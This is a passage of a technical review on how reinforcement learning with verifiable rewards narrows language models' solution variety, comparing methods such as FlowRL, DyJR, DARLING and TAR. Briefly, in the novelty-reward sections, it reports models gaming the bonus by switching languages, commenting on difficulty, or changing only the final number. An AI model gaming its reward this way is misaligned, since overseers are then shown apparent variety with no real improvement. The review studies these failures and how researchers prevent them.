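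### When a conversation feeds on itself

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), in which three copies of a model talked to one another for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no topic or goal. The vocabulary kept growing, but embeddings of the conversation soon stopped moving away from its starting point. Reddit discussions between people, matched for topic and length, moved further from theirs.

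Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of change, including different prompts, mixed model families and random disturbances every 30 rounds, but none reliably restored a wider range of coherent meaning. Some went beyond prompts and sampling, such as reinforcement learning for diversity. This made separate conversations differ more, but only because each one broke down into its own repetitive nonsense.

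Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but the distance of its text from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Text at that temperature may be mostly gibberish, and an embedding model could give gibberish similar embeddings throughout the conversation. Most conditions also had only three runs per model, so the experiment could have missed modest improvements.

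This is a different problem from getting several answers to one question. Each remark becomes part of the input for the next, so early habits reinforce themselves, whereas fresh attempts at a question don't carry this history. A single model continuing its own text showed a similar levelling off. In Llama 3 8B, Kong and colleagues found that some attention heads became more active as the conversation went on, and that these heads tended to retrieve and repeat earlier sequences.

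### Reaching answers the model still has

The more successful methods make the model start its answers differently. When the model writes a list of answers, the earlier ones are in its context, so it has to begin the next one differently. A plan sets the approach before the solution starts, and random vectors influence the first tokens most. But a different start helps only if the model can still complete the answer from that point.

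Countdown is the most direct test of this explanation. Zhou and Li used a solver to list the openings that could lead to a solution, then divided the attempts evenly among them. With the same token limit, this raised the step-275 model's coverage by 0.077 compared with ordinary sampling. It gave the step-50 model no significant advantage, as one would expect if that model still tried many openings unaided. Forcing the step-275 model to use a different first operation, without supplying the number to go with it, didn't help.

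Most questions have no solver to list workable openings, so the model has to propose them itself. It may leave out the approaches it no longer tries.

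## Do reward-matching and mode-covering objectives keep more solutions?

Several groups have changed the training objective so that the model doesn't lose those approaches. Some train the model to sample responses in proportion to reward instead of maximising reward. Others replace reverse KL with a mode-covering divergence. In theory, neither change is necessary when a checker gives every correct answer the same reward, because the optimum of ordinary KL-penalised training already keeps the reference model's relative odds among those answers. The value of these objectives therefore depends on their effects in real training runs.

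### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step and aims to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) sets out the theory. For a language model, one can picture the probability as a fixed amount of flow that starts at the empty response, splits at each choice of token and ends at the finished responses. A response with twice the reward should receive twice the flow.

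Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so for a language model the condition is simple:

Z × π(y) = R(y)

Here R(y) is the reward of response y, which must be positive. Z is the normalising constant, the sum of the rewards of all possible responses. Dividing by Z turns rewards into probabilities. The trajectory-balance loss measures how far a response is from meeting the condition:

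(log Z + log π(y) − log R(y))²

The first term, log Z, is the same for every response to a prompt. The second is the log-probability the model gives this response, and the third is the log of its reward. If the sum inside the brackets is positive, the response is too likely for its reward, and training makes it less likely. If the sum is negative, training makes the response more likely. There are too many possible responses to add up all their rewards, so the standard method learns log Z during training.

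Wrong answers get a reward of zero, which has no logarithm, so in practice R(y) is exp(r(y)/β), where r is the checker's reward. The table applies this to the toy policy with β = 1/15. The gap is the sum inside the brackets before training, assuming Z is correct.

| | A | B | C | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target from reward alone | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| Gap | 0.18 | −1.20 | −2.81 | 15.4 |
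| Target from reward × reference model | 0.769 | 0.192 | 0.038 | 0.000 |
| Gap | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.65 | 14.3 |

Matching reward alone gives A, B and C a third each. Putting the reference model inside the target brings back the odds of 20:5:1.

The first target doesn't work for text, although it looks better for variety. It gives each correct response a weight of e^15, or about 3.3 million, and each wrong one a weight of 1, so ten million wrong responses would outweigh the three correct ones. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 22.5 billion two-token texts, so nearly all of the target's probability would be on gibberish. Including the reference model in the target excludes the gibberish but also carries over the higher probability that model gives A.

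### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models with trajectory balance in *FlowRL*. They present the method as matching the full reward distribution instead of maximising reward. Their first formula has no reference model, but their final loss includes one, so the target is π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), divided by a constant. This is also the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning.

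They fit this target by minimising reverse KL, and they prove that the trajectory-balance loss has the same average gradient, apart from a constant factor. Their appendix rewrites the objective as the sum of the reward, the log-probability under the reference model and the policy's entropy H(π). But the last two combine into the usual penalty:

average of log π_ref(y) + H(π) = −KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this form, FlowRL maximises reward with a KL penalty, which, unlike an entropy bonus alone, takes the reference model into account. More generally, *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (2024) recasts GFlowNet training as reinforcement learning with rewards that depend on the policy's own probabilities.

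The differences are in the implementation. FlowRL uses a small network to predict log Z from the prompt, and it adjusts for rollouts that came from a slightly older version of the model. It also divides log-probabilities by response length so that long responses don't cause huge gradients. This division changes the target. If all responses have 1,000 tokens, the loss is zero for the policy that is optimal with a KL weight 1,000 times smaller, about 0.00007 instead of 0.067. Equally rewarded responses of the same length keep their relative odds, but any difference in reward now has an enormous effect.

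The next table compares FlowRL with PPO and GRPO. The maths columns give average accuracy on six benchmarks, and the LiveCodeBench columns are for a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| | Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, Qwen2.5-32B | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
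| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 32.8% | 52.3% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 37.4% | 56.3% |

FlowRL has the best average scores but doesn't lead on every benchmark. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 54.5% on AMC 2023, below GRPO's 64.5%. On LiveCodeBench, FlowRL led GRPO by 4.7 points with one attempt and 4.0 points with 16. If variety were the main benefit, the lead should grow with more attempts.

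Zhu and colleagues measured variety more directly by asking GPT-4o-mini to rate how much the strategies differed across 16 responses to each AIME problem. FlowRL scored 2.28, compared with 1.31 for PPO and 1.23 for GRPO. The ratings included wrong answers, which made up more than three quarters of FlowRL's responses. Much of the variety may therefore be in failed approaches.

The paper's worked example has a similar limitation. It gives only one response from each method, so it can't show variety between responses. The GRPO response kept applying the same inequality and failed. The FlowRL response is better, as it assumed that two sides of a box were equal and solved the resulting cubic equation.

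In Sinha and colleagues' HypoSpace tests of solution coverage, FlowRL found fewer valid hypotheses than GRPO on two of the three tasks.

### Does the normalising constant matter?

In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced FlowRL's learned log Z with random numbers. Average maths accuracy was 36.2% with the random numbers and 35.6% with the learned log Z.

This is because log Z adds the same amount to the gap of every response to a prompt. Probabilities must sum to one, so pushing every response up or down equally has no effect on average and only adds noise. In FlowRL this holds only approximately, because of length normalisation and out-of-date rollouts. The learned log Z can still do harm. In a FlowRL training log, the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps.

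GFlowRL estimates log Z from the rollouts instead. At the optimum, every response satisfies

log Z = r(y)/β + log π_ref(y) − log π(y)

so the program averages the right-hand side over the group. At the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, and the estimate is just the group's average reward divided by β. The gap for each response is then

(average reward − r(y)) / β

This is the signal GRPO uses, but without the division by the spread of rewards and with the sign reversed because training minimises the loss. The reference model has an effect only as the policy moves away from it. GFlowRL is therefore much closer to GRPO with a KL penalty than its name suggests.

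GFlowRL works better than FlowRL. Its average maths accuracy was 40.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, and its pass@16 on LiveCodeBench was 58.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Most of the maths improvement comes from a limit on extreme gaps, since accuracy was 37.0% without it. GFlowRL also trained stably on two larger models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, on which FlowRL failed to converge. On maths, it scored 78.3% with the smaller of these and 83.4% with the larger, compared with 75.8% and 82.4% for GRPO.

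A language model judge rated the variety of strategies at 3.93 out of 5 for GFlowRL, 2.64 for FlowRL and 1.21 for GRPO. Liu and colleagues followed the FlowRL procedure, so these ratings may count failed strategies too. On LiveCodeBench, GFlowRL led GRPO by just under six points both with one attempt and with 16, which again suggests better accuracy more than wider coverage.

### Removing only the wrong answers

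*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) starts by defining its target as the base model with the wrong answers removed.

p(y) = π_base(y) v(y) / Z

Here v(y) is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and Z is the base model's success rate, 0.52 in the toy policy. KL-penalised reinforcement learning approaches the same target as β goes to zero. Their method, α-DPG, therefore keeps the target and changes the divergence. A number α sets the balance, with forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1. Each sampled response earns the reward

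(p(y) / π(y))^(1−α) − 1

with an upper limit of 10 to keep training stable. Suppose training has already moved most of the probability to A. The table shows what each response then earns.

| | Target | Current probability | Reward, α = 0.25 | Reward, α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.77 | 0.95 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.75 | 0.00 |
| W | 0 | 0.01 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

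At α = 0.999, all correct responses get almost the same reward, as with an ordinary checker. At α = 0.25, B and C get much larger rewards than A, so training pushes the odds back towards the base model's 20:5:1. Dividing rewards by probabilities is similar, but it pushes towards equal shares. Neither method can reward C in a group where C doesn't appear.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method with Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write Lean proofs, and drew 256 attempts at each of 200 new theorems. GRPO without a KL penalty greatly increased pass@1, but at pass@16 the starting model was already ahead. With α = 0.999, the new method was about as accurate as GRPO and usually had better coverage. With α = 0.25, it had the highest pass@256 of any method tested, and its pass@1 was well above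 the starting model's but below GRPO's.

They attribute the loss of variety in ordinary training to reverse KL, but one of their own baselines is evidence against this. GRPO with a fairly strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) also raised pass@1 while keeping coverage close to the starting model's. The version with α = 0.25 did better, but the main comparison was with methods that had no KL penalty, which is a very different condition from having a reverse-KL penalty.

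If the model could match the target exactly, every α would lead to the same result. Kruszewski and colleagues say they don't know whether α matters because it changes the path of training or because the model can't match the target. They suggest raising α gradually during training to find out.

They also counted the proof commands and earlier theorems used in each model's attempts. Models with more variety in these tended to have higher pass@256 and lower pass@1. This is better evidence about methods than pass@k alone, though it comes from one task and one starting model.

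### Matching rewards within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* introduces DMPO, which adds a matching term to GRPO. Within each group of rollouts, DMPO computes a target share for each rollout, proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ controls how strongly it matters. It also computes the model's share, proportional to exp(φ), where φ is the rollout's average log-probability per token. The matching term is the average squared difference between the two shares. The paper describes this as an approximation to forward KL that avoids very large gradients.

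Averaging log-probabilities over tokens makes the term weak for long responses. Suppose two correct responses each have 200 tokens and one is 20 times as likely as the other. Their average log-probabilities differ by only 0.015, which gives them model shares of 50.4% and 49.6%. The target is 50% each, so the imbalance barely affects the loss. Repeated copies of a common method also count separately, and a method absent from the group gets no share.

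DMPO nevertheless scored higher than GRPO. The main test used hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, and scored each answer against a conventional program's solution, with zero for an invalid answer. DMPO averaged 43.9% on text problems and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. Average pass@1 on six maths benchmarks was 44.5% for DMPO, 42.5% for GRPO and 40.2% for FlowRL.

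These scores measure how good an answer is, not how many different answers the model can give. Training with the matching term alone, without the GRPO loss, gave a score of 38.5% on image problems, almost the same as GRPO's. During training, DMPO had lower entropy than GRPO and longer responses (roughly 400 tokens, compared with under 200). The paper calls the low entropy "structured diversity", but longer reasoning could explain the better answers without any increase in variety.

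### Rehearsing problems the model already solves

DPH-RL, the method in *The Choice of Divergence*, treats easy and hard problems differently. Before training, the model attempts each problem eight times. The problems it usually solves go into a rehearsal set, each with a saved correct response. On all other problems, the model trains on reward alone, with no KL penalty. On the rehearsal set, it gets no reward, and the loss penalises it for moving away from its original answers.

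One version uses forward KL, which here amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own earlier correct responses. The other uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares each of two distributions with their average:

JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

Jensen–Shannon never exceeds log 2, while forward KL can grow without limit.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after training on BIRD, a set of database questions that the model answers by writing SQL queries. Spider is a similar set that wasn't in the training data. The columns for one answer use greedy decoding.

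| | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Jensen–Shannon, all problems in both sets | 57.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% |

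On BIRD, forward and reverse KL have nearly the same pass@16, and both are about four points better than no penalty. DPH-RL's advantage appears on Spider, so the method may protect old skills more than variety on the training task. Maths tests of the same model support this. Its average score with 8 to 64 attempts was 60.4% before SQL training, 48.5% after training with the reverse-KL penalty and 61.0% after training with forward-KL rehearsal.

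After training on maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose from 65.4% to 67.7% with GRPO and to 70.7% with Jensen–Shannon rehearsal. The averages cover seven benchmarks with 8 to 64 attempts. Llama's average fell from 55.1% to 51.8% with GRPO, but only to about 54% with rehearsal.

These comparisons change more than the divergence. DPH-RL also rehearses saved responses to selected problems, and the penalty weight is 0.2 for the Jensen–Shannon version in the table but 0.01 for reverse KL. With a weight of 0.01, Jensen–Shannon rehearsal had a pass@16 of 68.1% on BIRD, hardly better than GRPO. Rehearsing every problem (last row of the table) raised pass@16 on BIRD above its original level but made single answers less accurate than with GRPO.

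### Replaying recent successes

Rehearsing the original model's answers can't protect a method that the model discovers during training, so *DyJR* (2026) stores the model's own correct rollouts from the last eight training steps. During the first 20 steps, when variety falls fastest, the number of correct rollouts saved from each step is capped at 20% of that step's rollouts. The cap is 5% after that.

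The model gets no further reward for these saved responses. Instead, a Jensen–Shannon penalty discourages it from moving their token probabilities far from what they were when it wrote the responses. The penalty pulls less strongly than forward KL: if a token's probability halves, the pull on its log-probability is about 0.2, compared with 1 for forward KL. If the probability falls to a hundredth of its original value, the pull is only 0.04. The penalty can therefore slow the loss of a method much better than it can restore a lost one.

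The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths and then had GPT-5.6 Sol sort 16 responses to each of 50 problems by strategy.

| | Average accuracy, six maths benchmarks | Strategies per problem | Problems with at least two strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.6% | 2.6 | 78% |
| GRPO | 29.8% | 1.3 | 12% |
| DyJR | 34.1% | 2.2 | 58% |

The count includes coherent strategies that lead to wrong answers, so the base model's figure partly reflects its errors. Wrong answers can't easily explain why DyJR has more strategies than GRPO, because DyJR is also more accurate. This comparison is some of the best evidence that a training penalty can preserve different methods, though it relies on only 50 problems and one judge.

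In a second test, the researchers taught a model five families of SQL solutions, each with an opening that identified it. After GRPO, all 32 responses to a question came from a single family for 95% of the questions. After DyJR, the responses included at least two families for 89% of them.

DyJR also raised pass@k on BeyondAIME, a set of hard maths problems, and the improvement continued up to 1,024 attempts. On the SQL benchmarks, the gains over GRPO were larger with 16 attempts than with one.

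| | BIRD, pass@1 | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@1 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.4% | 68.4% | 72.5% | 80.3% |
| DPH-RL | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| DyJR | 62.7% | 72.9% | 77.5% | 87.3% |

The choice of divergence explains only part of the improvement. Training directly on the rewards of the same saved responses gave an average maths accuracy of 32.6%, so the saved responses account for 2.8 of the 4.3 points gained over GRPO. The Jensen–Shannon penalty added the other 1.5. Replacing it with forward KL gave 32.5%, and reverse KL gave 29.4%, but each of these alternatives had only one run.

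### When reverse KL does better

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found the opposite ranking when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths with each direction of KL. In one matched comparison, pass@16 averaged 52.4% over six benchmarks with reverse KL and 47.8% with forward KL. Forward KL was ahead only on AIME 2025. They suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for maths.

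The source of the responses may also matter. Yao and colleagues estimated forward KL from the current model's rollouts, which rarely include a solution method that the model has nearly stopped using. DPH-RL and DyJR calculate their penalties on saved responses, so a solution method can stay in the training data after the model stops sampling it.

Their main proposal concerns how GRPO applies the penalty. An early token affects all the text that follows, and therefore how far later tokens stray from the reference model. The usual penalty charges each token only for its own deviation. Their method, FRPO, also charges it for the deviations that come after it, by subtracting this sum from the training signal for token t:

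β × Σ log(π / π_ref), summed over token t and all later tokens

The table gives pass@16 averaged over the same six benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.2% | 47.5% | 55.6% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 49.5% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| GRPO, usual penalty | 50.9% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| FRPO (reverse KL) | 52.2% | 66.6% | 72.6% |

FRPO beat penalty-free GRPO for all three models. This is hard to reconcile with the view that reverse KL inevitably lowers pass@k. GRPO with the usual penalty did slightly better than FRPO for the 4-billion-parameter model and much worse for the largest.

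The usual penalty may also have the wrong label. For each token, many GRPO programs calculate

u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref / π

The average value of this expression is the reverse KL. Its gradient, however, is (1 − u) times the gradient of log π. Averaged over tokens that the model samples, this becomes

−Σ π_ref × (gradient of log π)

which is the gradient of forward KL for the next token. A penalty that researchers describe as reverse KL can therefore train the model as a forward-KL penalty would, at least within the responses that it still generates. Experiments that use this formula can't show that reverse KL causes the loss of variety.

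## Does rewarding coverage or novelty directly work better?

Most of these methods protect variety by limiting how much training can change the model's probabilities. A more direct approach is to change the reward. One version scores a group of attempts together, and another gives a bonus to responses that differ from the rest.

### Training for the best of k attempts

Ordinary RLVR maximises p, the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. Pass@k training maximises pass@k instead. By the chain rule, the gradient of pass@k contains the derivative that Yuan and colleagues used:

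k(1 − p)^(k−1) × (gradient of p)

Pass@k training therefore multiplies the ordinary update for each problem by a weight that is largest when p is small. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large update, however, because the ordinary update is tiny for a problem that the model rarely solves. If a single softmax score controls success, the gradient of p is p(1 − p), which gives these average updates:

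| Success rate p | Weight at k = 8 | Ordinary update | Pass@8 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.94 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 7.46 | 0.010 | 0.074 |
| 0.1 | 3.83 | 0.090 | 0.344 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.250 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.090 | 0.000 |

Ordinary training makes its largest updates on problems that the model solves half the time, while pass@k training makes its largest updates on problems with a success rate of 1/(k + 1), or 1/9 for k = 8. This shifts training towards harder problems, but mainly ones that the model already solves occasionally.

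The weight doesn't favour rare methods within a problem. In the toy policy, it multiplies the updates for A, B, C and W by the same number, so the odds of A to C still reach 54 by the time accuracy is 90%. At that point the weight for k = 8 is below one in a million, and training on the problem nearly stops. Ordinary training continues towards 99% accuracy, where the odds are 176. Pass@k training can therefore preserve some variety on a problem by stopping early, but this leaves accuracy lower.

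### When the signal disappears

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, objects that the training signal vanishes when p, the probability that a sampled answer is correct, is near 0 or 1. When p is near 1, the weight on the gradient is near zero. When p is near 0, the weight is near its maximum, but training has to estimate the gradient from samples, and no weight can help when none of them is correct. Yu concludes that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but may be unsuitable as an objective.

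Ordinary GRPO, like pass@k training, lacks a signal on unsolved problems. A weak signal on solved problems can be an advantage, and Bayesian Boundary Gating deliberately gives those problems less weight.

Some estimates of the pass@k gradient get no signal from many groups of responses. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyses one that compares the group's result with and without each response. It gives a signal only when exactly one of the k responses is correct, which happens in 38% of groups of eight at p = 0.1 but only 3% at p = 0.5. Drawing more than k responses helps, but *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that the weight is still zero when fewer than k − 1 responses are wrong. With 16 responses and k = 8, a group with ten or more correct responses gives no signal.

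Yu also states that the pass@k gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary one. This is true for a single problem, but training adds up the gradients of many problems, and weighting them differently can change the direction of the total. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found such a change on maths problems. With equal weights, the combined update would have raised pass@1. The pass@k weights differed by a factor of more than 10^28. At k = 15, a problem the model never solves gets 10^28 times the weight of one it solves 99% of the time. The gradients of the heavily weighted hard problems conflicted with pass@1, and so did the weighted total.

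Experiments disagree about how often improving pass@k lowers pass@1. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that pass@k kept rising with more training, and that pass@1 rose too. *F-GRPO* (2026), which also reduces the weight of easy problems, reports that its strongest setting sometimes raised pass@256 further but more often lowered pass@1. This tradeoff probably depends on k and on whether practice on hard problems helps or harms performance on easier ones.

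Pass@k comparisons can also depend on the token limit for each response. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tested nine public RLVR models for the familiar pattern in which the base model overtakes the trained one at large k. With limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, none of the crossovers was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The curves for DeepScaleR-1.5B didn't cross at a limit of 8,000 tokens, but they did at 32,000, and that crossover had statistical support. Base models tend to write longer responses, so a tight limit cuts off more of their answers.

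### Giving credit for the best score

Programming problems allow partial credit, such as the share of tests that a program passes. *The Best of N Worlds* therefore trains for max@k, the expected highest score among k responses. When responses are scored only as right or wrong, max@k is the same as pass@k.

The method draws n responses and considers every possible subset of size k. For each response, it takes the highest score from each subset that contains it, adds these up, and divides by the total number of subsets. Suppose the responses are four programs that score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and k is 2. Across the six possible pairs, the programs receive 0.28, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.50. The average is 0.35, so training encourages only the best program. It discourages the one that scored 0.5, even though that score was above the original average.

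The method raised max@k by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods. In a separate comparison in the paper, on CodeContests, GRPO with partial credit raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 21.1% to 25.7% and lowered pass@128 from 54.1% to 51.6%. With a pass-or-fail reward, the two scores fell to 9.2% and 22.7%. Pass-or-fail rewards have improved pass@1 in many other experiments, so the pass-or-fail run may have gone wrong.

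Like pass@k, max@k takes no account of whether the good responses differ.

### Rewarding quality and difference together

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, which multiplies each response's quality score by the share of other responses in its group that differ from it in meaning. A trained classifier labels whether two responses mean the same thing.

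Suppose a group of eight responses contains a correct response A three times, a different correct response B once, and a wrong response W four times. Each A differs from five of the seven others, so it gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. B differs from all seven and gets 1, and W gets 0. After subtracting the group average, the three copies of A together are reinforced 1.6 times as strongly as B, compared with three times under GRPO. If A appears seven times and B once, each A gets only 1/7, and training moves probability from A to B. GRPO would make no update from that group because all eight responses are correct.

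They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 user requests. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare responses with those of another system.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct responses on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without dividing by the spread of rewards | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Quality × share of new four-word sequences | 53.8% | 3.59 |
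| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING also leaves out GRPO's division by the spread of rewards. This change alone accounts for more than half of its quality gain but very little of its gain in variety. However, DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's, so the benchmark measures something very close to the training reward.

The maths results don't have this problem. With Qwen3-4B-Base, DARLING averaged 26.9% on pass@1 across four competition benchmarks, compared with 23.4% for GRPO, and 61.0% on pass@128, compared with 53.4%. With the 14-billion-parameter version, DARLING led by 1.9 points on pass@1 and 10.2 on pass@128. We would expect wider coverage to produce a lead that grows with the number of attempts. FlowRL's lead over GRPO on programming problems didn't grow this way.

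### Rewarding rare final answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compare only final answers, so they don't need a classifier. They found that training reduced the number of different answers even on problems the model had never solved. Those problems give GRPO no reward signal, so this loss of variety must have spread from other problems through the shared weights.

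The simplest method adds a bonus of 1/√N for an answer that the model has given N times before. It helped the model solve more training problems but didn't reliably improve test results. A second version subtracts a constant from this bonus. If the constant is 0.5, the bonus becomes a penalty for any answer that has appeared more than four times. A third version penalises repeated answers within the current group. Averaged over four maths benchmarks and three runs, the second and third versions beat GRPO on nearly every measure from pass@1 to pass@32.

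Like inverse probability scaling applied to final answers, these bonuses can't preserve different methods for a problem with one right answer. They mainly spread out the wrong answers, which may help the model find the right one. The model can also get a bonus without changing its reasoning, just by writing a different number at the end. Song and colleagues prevent this by leaving the final answer out of the update, so training changes only the reasoning before it.

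### Novelty in preference training

With DPO, a developer can encourage variety just by changing which pairs of responses the model trains on. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, DivPO, that samples many responses to a prompt and scores them. It uses the most unusual of the high-scoring responses as the preferred one and the most typical of the low-scoring responses as the rejected one.

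In the first DivPO experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to invent people, each with a first name, city of birth and occupation. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. DivPO raised the share of unique attributes by up to 30% over the original model and up to 45.6% over DPO. On a story-writing task, variety rose by 74.6% with similar win rates. In the DARLING experiments, the DivPO model produced 4.34 distinct responses, about twice as many as GRPO, but its AlpacaEval win rate was five points lower.

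*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MODA, which puts a numbered role in the system prompt and trains the model to answer the same request differently in each of six roles. Each response's diversity reward is its embedding distance from the nearest other response. Two copies of an unusual idea therefore get no diversity reward, whereas an average distance would still reward both. Without a role number, the model answers in its usual way, so users can ask for variety only when it is useful.

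After MODA training, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 responses, compared with 18 before. On a wider set of tasks, MODA had an embedding diversity of 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO, and its average accuracy on general benchmarks was 7 points higher. The training reward was an embedding distance, which favours MODA on embedding diversity. MODA also uses six role numbers, which create six different prompts, and changing the prompt can increase variety without any training.

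### Variety in the wrong places

Rewarding difference can make a model produce useless differences. When Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of new four-word sequences, the maths model learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was. Its average pass@1 fell below GRPO's. To discourage such differences, MODA penalises excessive length and language switching, and gives no diversity reward to responses below a quality threshold.

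Wrong answers are an even easier source of variety. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) compares several methods on six maths benchmarks. R1-Zero-Div adds an entropy bonus to above-average responses. DQO rewards each response for how much it adds to the variety of its group. TAR is the paper's own method. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The last column covers only problems with at least two correct responses, and this set of problems differs from model to model.

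| | pass@1 | pass@8 | Embedding distance, all responses | Embedding distance, correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.9% | 44.2% | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| GRPO | 24.8% | 45.4% | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| R1-Zero-Div | 5.3% | 18.9% | 0.202 | 0.092 |
| DQO | 14.7% | 29.8% | 0.457 | 0.053 |
| TAR | 24.9% | 46.9% | 0.073 | 0.047 |

Across all responses, DQO's embedding distance is nearly six times the original model's. Among correct responses, it is slightly lower than the original's, so the extra variety is in the wrong answers. R1-Zero-Div scores almost perfectly on another measure, the share of equations that are unique (98.7%), but it solves only about one problem in 20. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DQO's correct responses were more varied than the original's, but pass@1 fell from 36.7% before training to 33.0%.

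### Replaying what the model is losing

A reward for difference also can't bring back a method that no longer appears in the rollouts. Li and colleagues simulated training with two groups of correct responses that earned the same reward. In 92.4% of 900 runs, at least one group became so rare within 1,000 steps that its expected count fell below one per set of rollouts. Only 2.6% of those recovered in the next 200 steps, even though the simulations included a KL penalty.

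TAR therefore saves up to three varied correct solutions to each problem before training starts. It then trains the model to imitate a saved solution only if the model has become less likely to write it, and does so more strongly the further the probability has fallen. GRPO had reduced the embedding distance between correct responses, and TAR reversed about half of that reduction for the smaller model and a little less than half for the larger one.

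The accuracy gains are less certain. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average pass@1 was 41.2% with TAR and 37.9% with GRPO. Half of that difference comes from four of the 40 problems in AMC 2023, where each model answered each problem once.

### Strategies defined by how they learn

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, make the strongest claim about lost methods: that RLVR concentrates on one strategy per problem, and that this eventually makes accuracy collapse. They define a strategy by how responses react to training. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of response i. An update on response j, with learning rate η and reward signal Aⱼ, changes the log-probability of response i by about

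η × Aⱼ × (gᵢ · gⱼ)

Two responses belong to the same strategy if this dot product is positive and updates on any other response affect both almost identically. In the toy policy, the product is 0.60 for A with itself and −0.10 for A with B, so rewarding A makes B less likely. On MATH-500, solutions that a language model classified as using the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions using different methods. This supports the definition, although training could still affect two versions of one method differently.

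Their first theorem covers GRPO and two variants, DAPO and GSPO, without a penalty for leaving the reference model. It assumes large training and test sets from the same distribution, test accuracy that stays between 0 and 1, and

learning rate ≪ clipping limit < 1 ≪ response length ≪ 1/(learning rate) ≪ (response length)³

The clipping limit restricts how much a single update can change the model. A learning rate of one in a million and responses of 1,000 tokens satisfy the theorem's conditions. The theorem then implies that, with high probability, one strategy holds nearly all the probability for each problem after far fewer steps than a response has tokens.

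Concentration is less extreme in measurements on real models. In the DyJR experiment, the GRPO model still used at least two strategies on 12% of problems. In Olmo 3, RLVR barely reduced the variety of first calculations.

Under the second theorem, a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies across the test set to reach a given accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that concentration must eventually reduce accuracy. This conclusion is less convincing, because a toy policy that always uses A is perfectly accurate. In the overtraining experiment by Yuan and colleagues, pass@256 fell for 15 epochs while accuracy on new problems stayed level.

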